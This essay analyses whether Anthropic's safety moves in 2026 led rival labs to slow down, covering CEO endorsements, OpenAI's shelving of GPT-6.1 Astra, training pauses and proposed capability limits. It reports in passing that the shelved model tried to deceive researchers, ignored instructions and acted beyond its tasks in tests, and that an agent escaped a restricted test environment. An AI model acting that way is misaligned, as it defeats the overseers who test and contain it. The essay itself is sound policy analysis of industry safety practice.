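Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed an hour and a half after that, and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Musk's agreement is the most surprising of the three because he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. None of these posts committed a company to any delay.

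Altman was already moving in this direction. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting. By then OpenAI had also publicly called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

The companies had other reasons to agree. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, with elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and Siddiqui notes that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he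 said, their statements would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they govern.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. This looks more like influence than the general endorsements do, because he was responding within days to a specific commitment Anthropic had just made. If OpenAI follows through, however, it will be harder to tell whether Anthropic's example was the cause, because a White House accord soon urged similar steps across the industry.

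### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

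Cancelling a finished model costs more than publishing a framework. Still, a company that cared only about money might have done the same. GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it could handle more work without human help, and few customers would want to leave a model unsupervised if it ignored instructions. OpenAI also had newer products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models that same month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

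OpenAI's pauses in training raise a similar problem. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online commenters who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the two apart. The article also gives reasons OpenAI might have preferred not to pause. Its revenue was well behind Anthropic's, its investors were disappointed, and it estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

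OpenAI later disclosed another pause, in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. It said the pause had "a real competitive cost". Together, these episodes are fairly good evidence that OpenAI slowed some of its work for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of Anthropic.

### A shared limit

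On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two men didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

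They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often use loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's loss figures a few days earlier.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve, described this as a response in kind, and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. This is the clearest case of one lab matching another's step towards slowing down and citing the rival's action as its reason, and Anthropic was the one that followed. However, the step required relatively little sacrifice, and neither company slowed down by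 taking it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubted that loss would work as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at solving problems and writing code. Labs could also game it, and a cap might push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

The form of a limit also affects who gains from it. Suppose one lab is at 100 on some scale of capability, another is at 90, and both gain 10 a month. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after one month and let the other catch up a month later. Limiting gains to 5 a month would keep them 10 points apart. OpenAI, which trailed on revenue, proposed ceilings, while Amodei had called for limits on the rate of progress. This would be consistent with each side favoring the limit that helped it, but revenue is a poor guide to who has the more capable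 models, and safety could justify either form.

### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic explains its influence on competitors as a "race to the top". Amodei describes three routes for this influence. Rivals feel pressure to match practices that attract recruits, they can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He says the recruiting pressure works "almost without fail", but he calls the practice only "X", so readers can't check the claim against a specific case.

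Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He finds Anthropic the most striking example because it talks the most about safety. He thinks the companies created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years, and could have kept it from escalating by pressing to make their voluntary commitments law.

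Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but matters less to him than commercial ambition, since he wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. OpenAI, by contrast, had just postponed its own offering, citing its safety work, though its losses may also have been a reason. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt testing practices it already has, and that Anthropic will revise them whenever they hinder it.

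Some of Amodei's positions don't fit that account well. In passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted favourable rules would probably ask for both protections. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The week of the Pentagon dispute supports his view, because Anthropic held firm on weapons and surveillance within days of dropping its general pause rule.

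The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because in Amodei's account rivals also follow incentives when they adopt a safety practice to help them hire. The main question is how expensive a practice can become before rivals stop copying it. Suppose a practice costs a company $5 million a year and helps it keep ten researchers, each worth $1 million a year to it. The company will adopt the practice out of self-interest. But if the practice is a delay that costs $1 billion, the company would have to keep more than a thousand such researchers to justify it. The record fits this pattern reasonably well, since rivals have readily copied documents and endorsed principles, whereas OpenAI's costlier pauses followed accidents and alarming test results.

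### What evidence would settle the question

Differences between competitors could help show whether recruitment or regulation is the main cause of the race to the top. If it is recruitment, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should adopt its practices first, and Chinese labs, which seldom compete with it for staff, should hardly respond. If it is regulation, companies should change their practices together when a law takes effect, whether or not they lose staff to Anthropic. Labs already know which offers candidates decline and why, and an outside researcher could compare their records of this with the dates when each lab changed its practices.

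Another test is how competitors respond when Anthropic drops a practice. Anthropic ended its pause rule in February 2026, and OpenAI still applied its own framework that August. But the Hugging Face incident happened in between and might have made any lab more careful. The test would be cleaner if no law required the practice and no such incident happened around the time Anthropic dropped it.

Internal records would be more revealing than either. The Musk lawsuit made public an email that explains OpenAI's founding much better than the company's announcement does. Minutes of the meetings where OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might show whether anyone mentioned Anthropic, and whether they saw its restraint as an example to follow or a competitive opportunity.

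Researchers also need to know whether a lab has slowed down at all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures would change if labs coordinated on pace, so the figures could serve as a baseline. But METR found that much of the confidential evidence about Anthropic's pace had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

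Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will stay independent. If they earn far less than the lab's engineers, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab, and if the lab's funders pay them as much as the engineers, they will depend on the industry they are checking. Evaluators who worked at several labs could still establish whether one lab's delay came before or after another's and what each lab knew about the other at the time, which no outsider can do at present.

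| Episode | Could rivals see it? | What rivals did next | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Yes | Google kept going, then sped up after ChatGPT | Threat to Google's search business |
| Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Yes | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Commercial opportunity; cautious staff had left |
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | No | OpenAI launched ChatGPT, reportedly in a hurry | Rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic |
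| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Yes | Most large American labs published frameworks | Summits, METR's work and later laws |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | Yes | OpenAI took classified work and announced limits of its own | Talks had probably already begun |
| Amodei's pacing essay, 2026 | Yes | Rival leaders endorsed it; OpenAI promised to admit evaluators and shelved a model | Accidents, threat of regulation, scarce computing power, flaws in the model |
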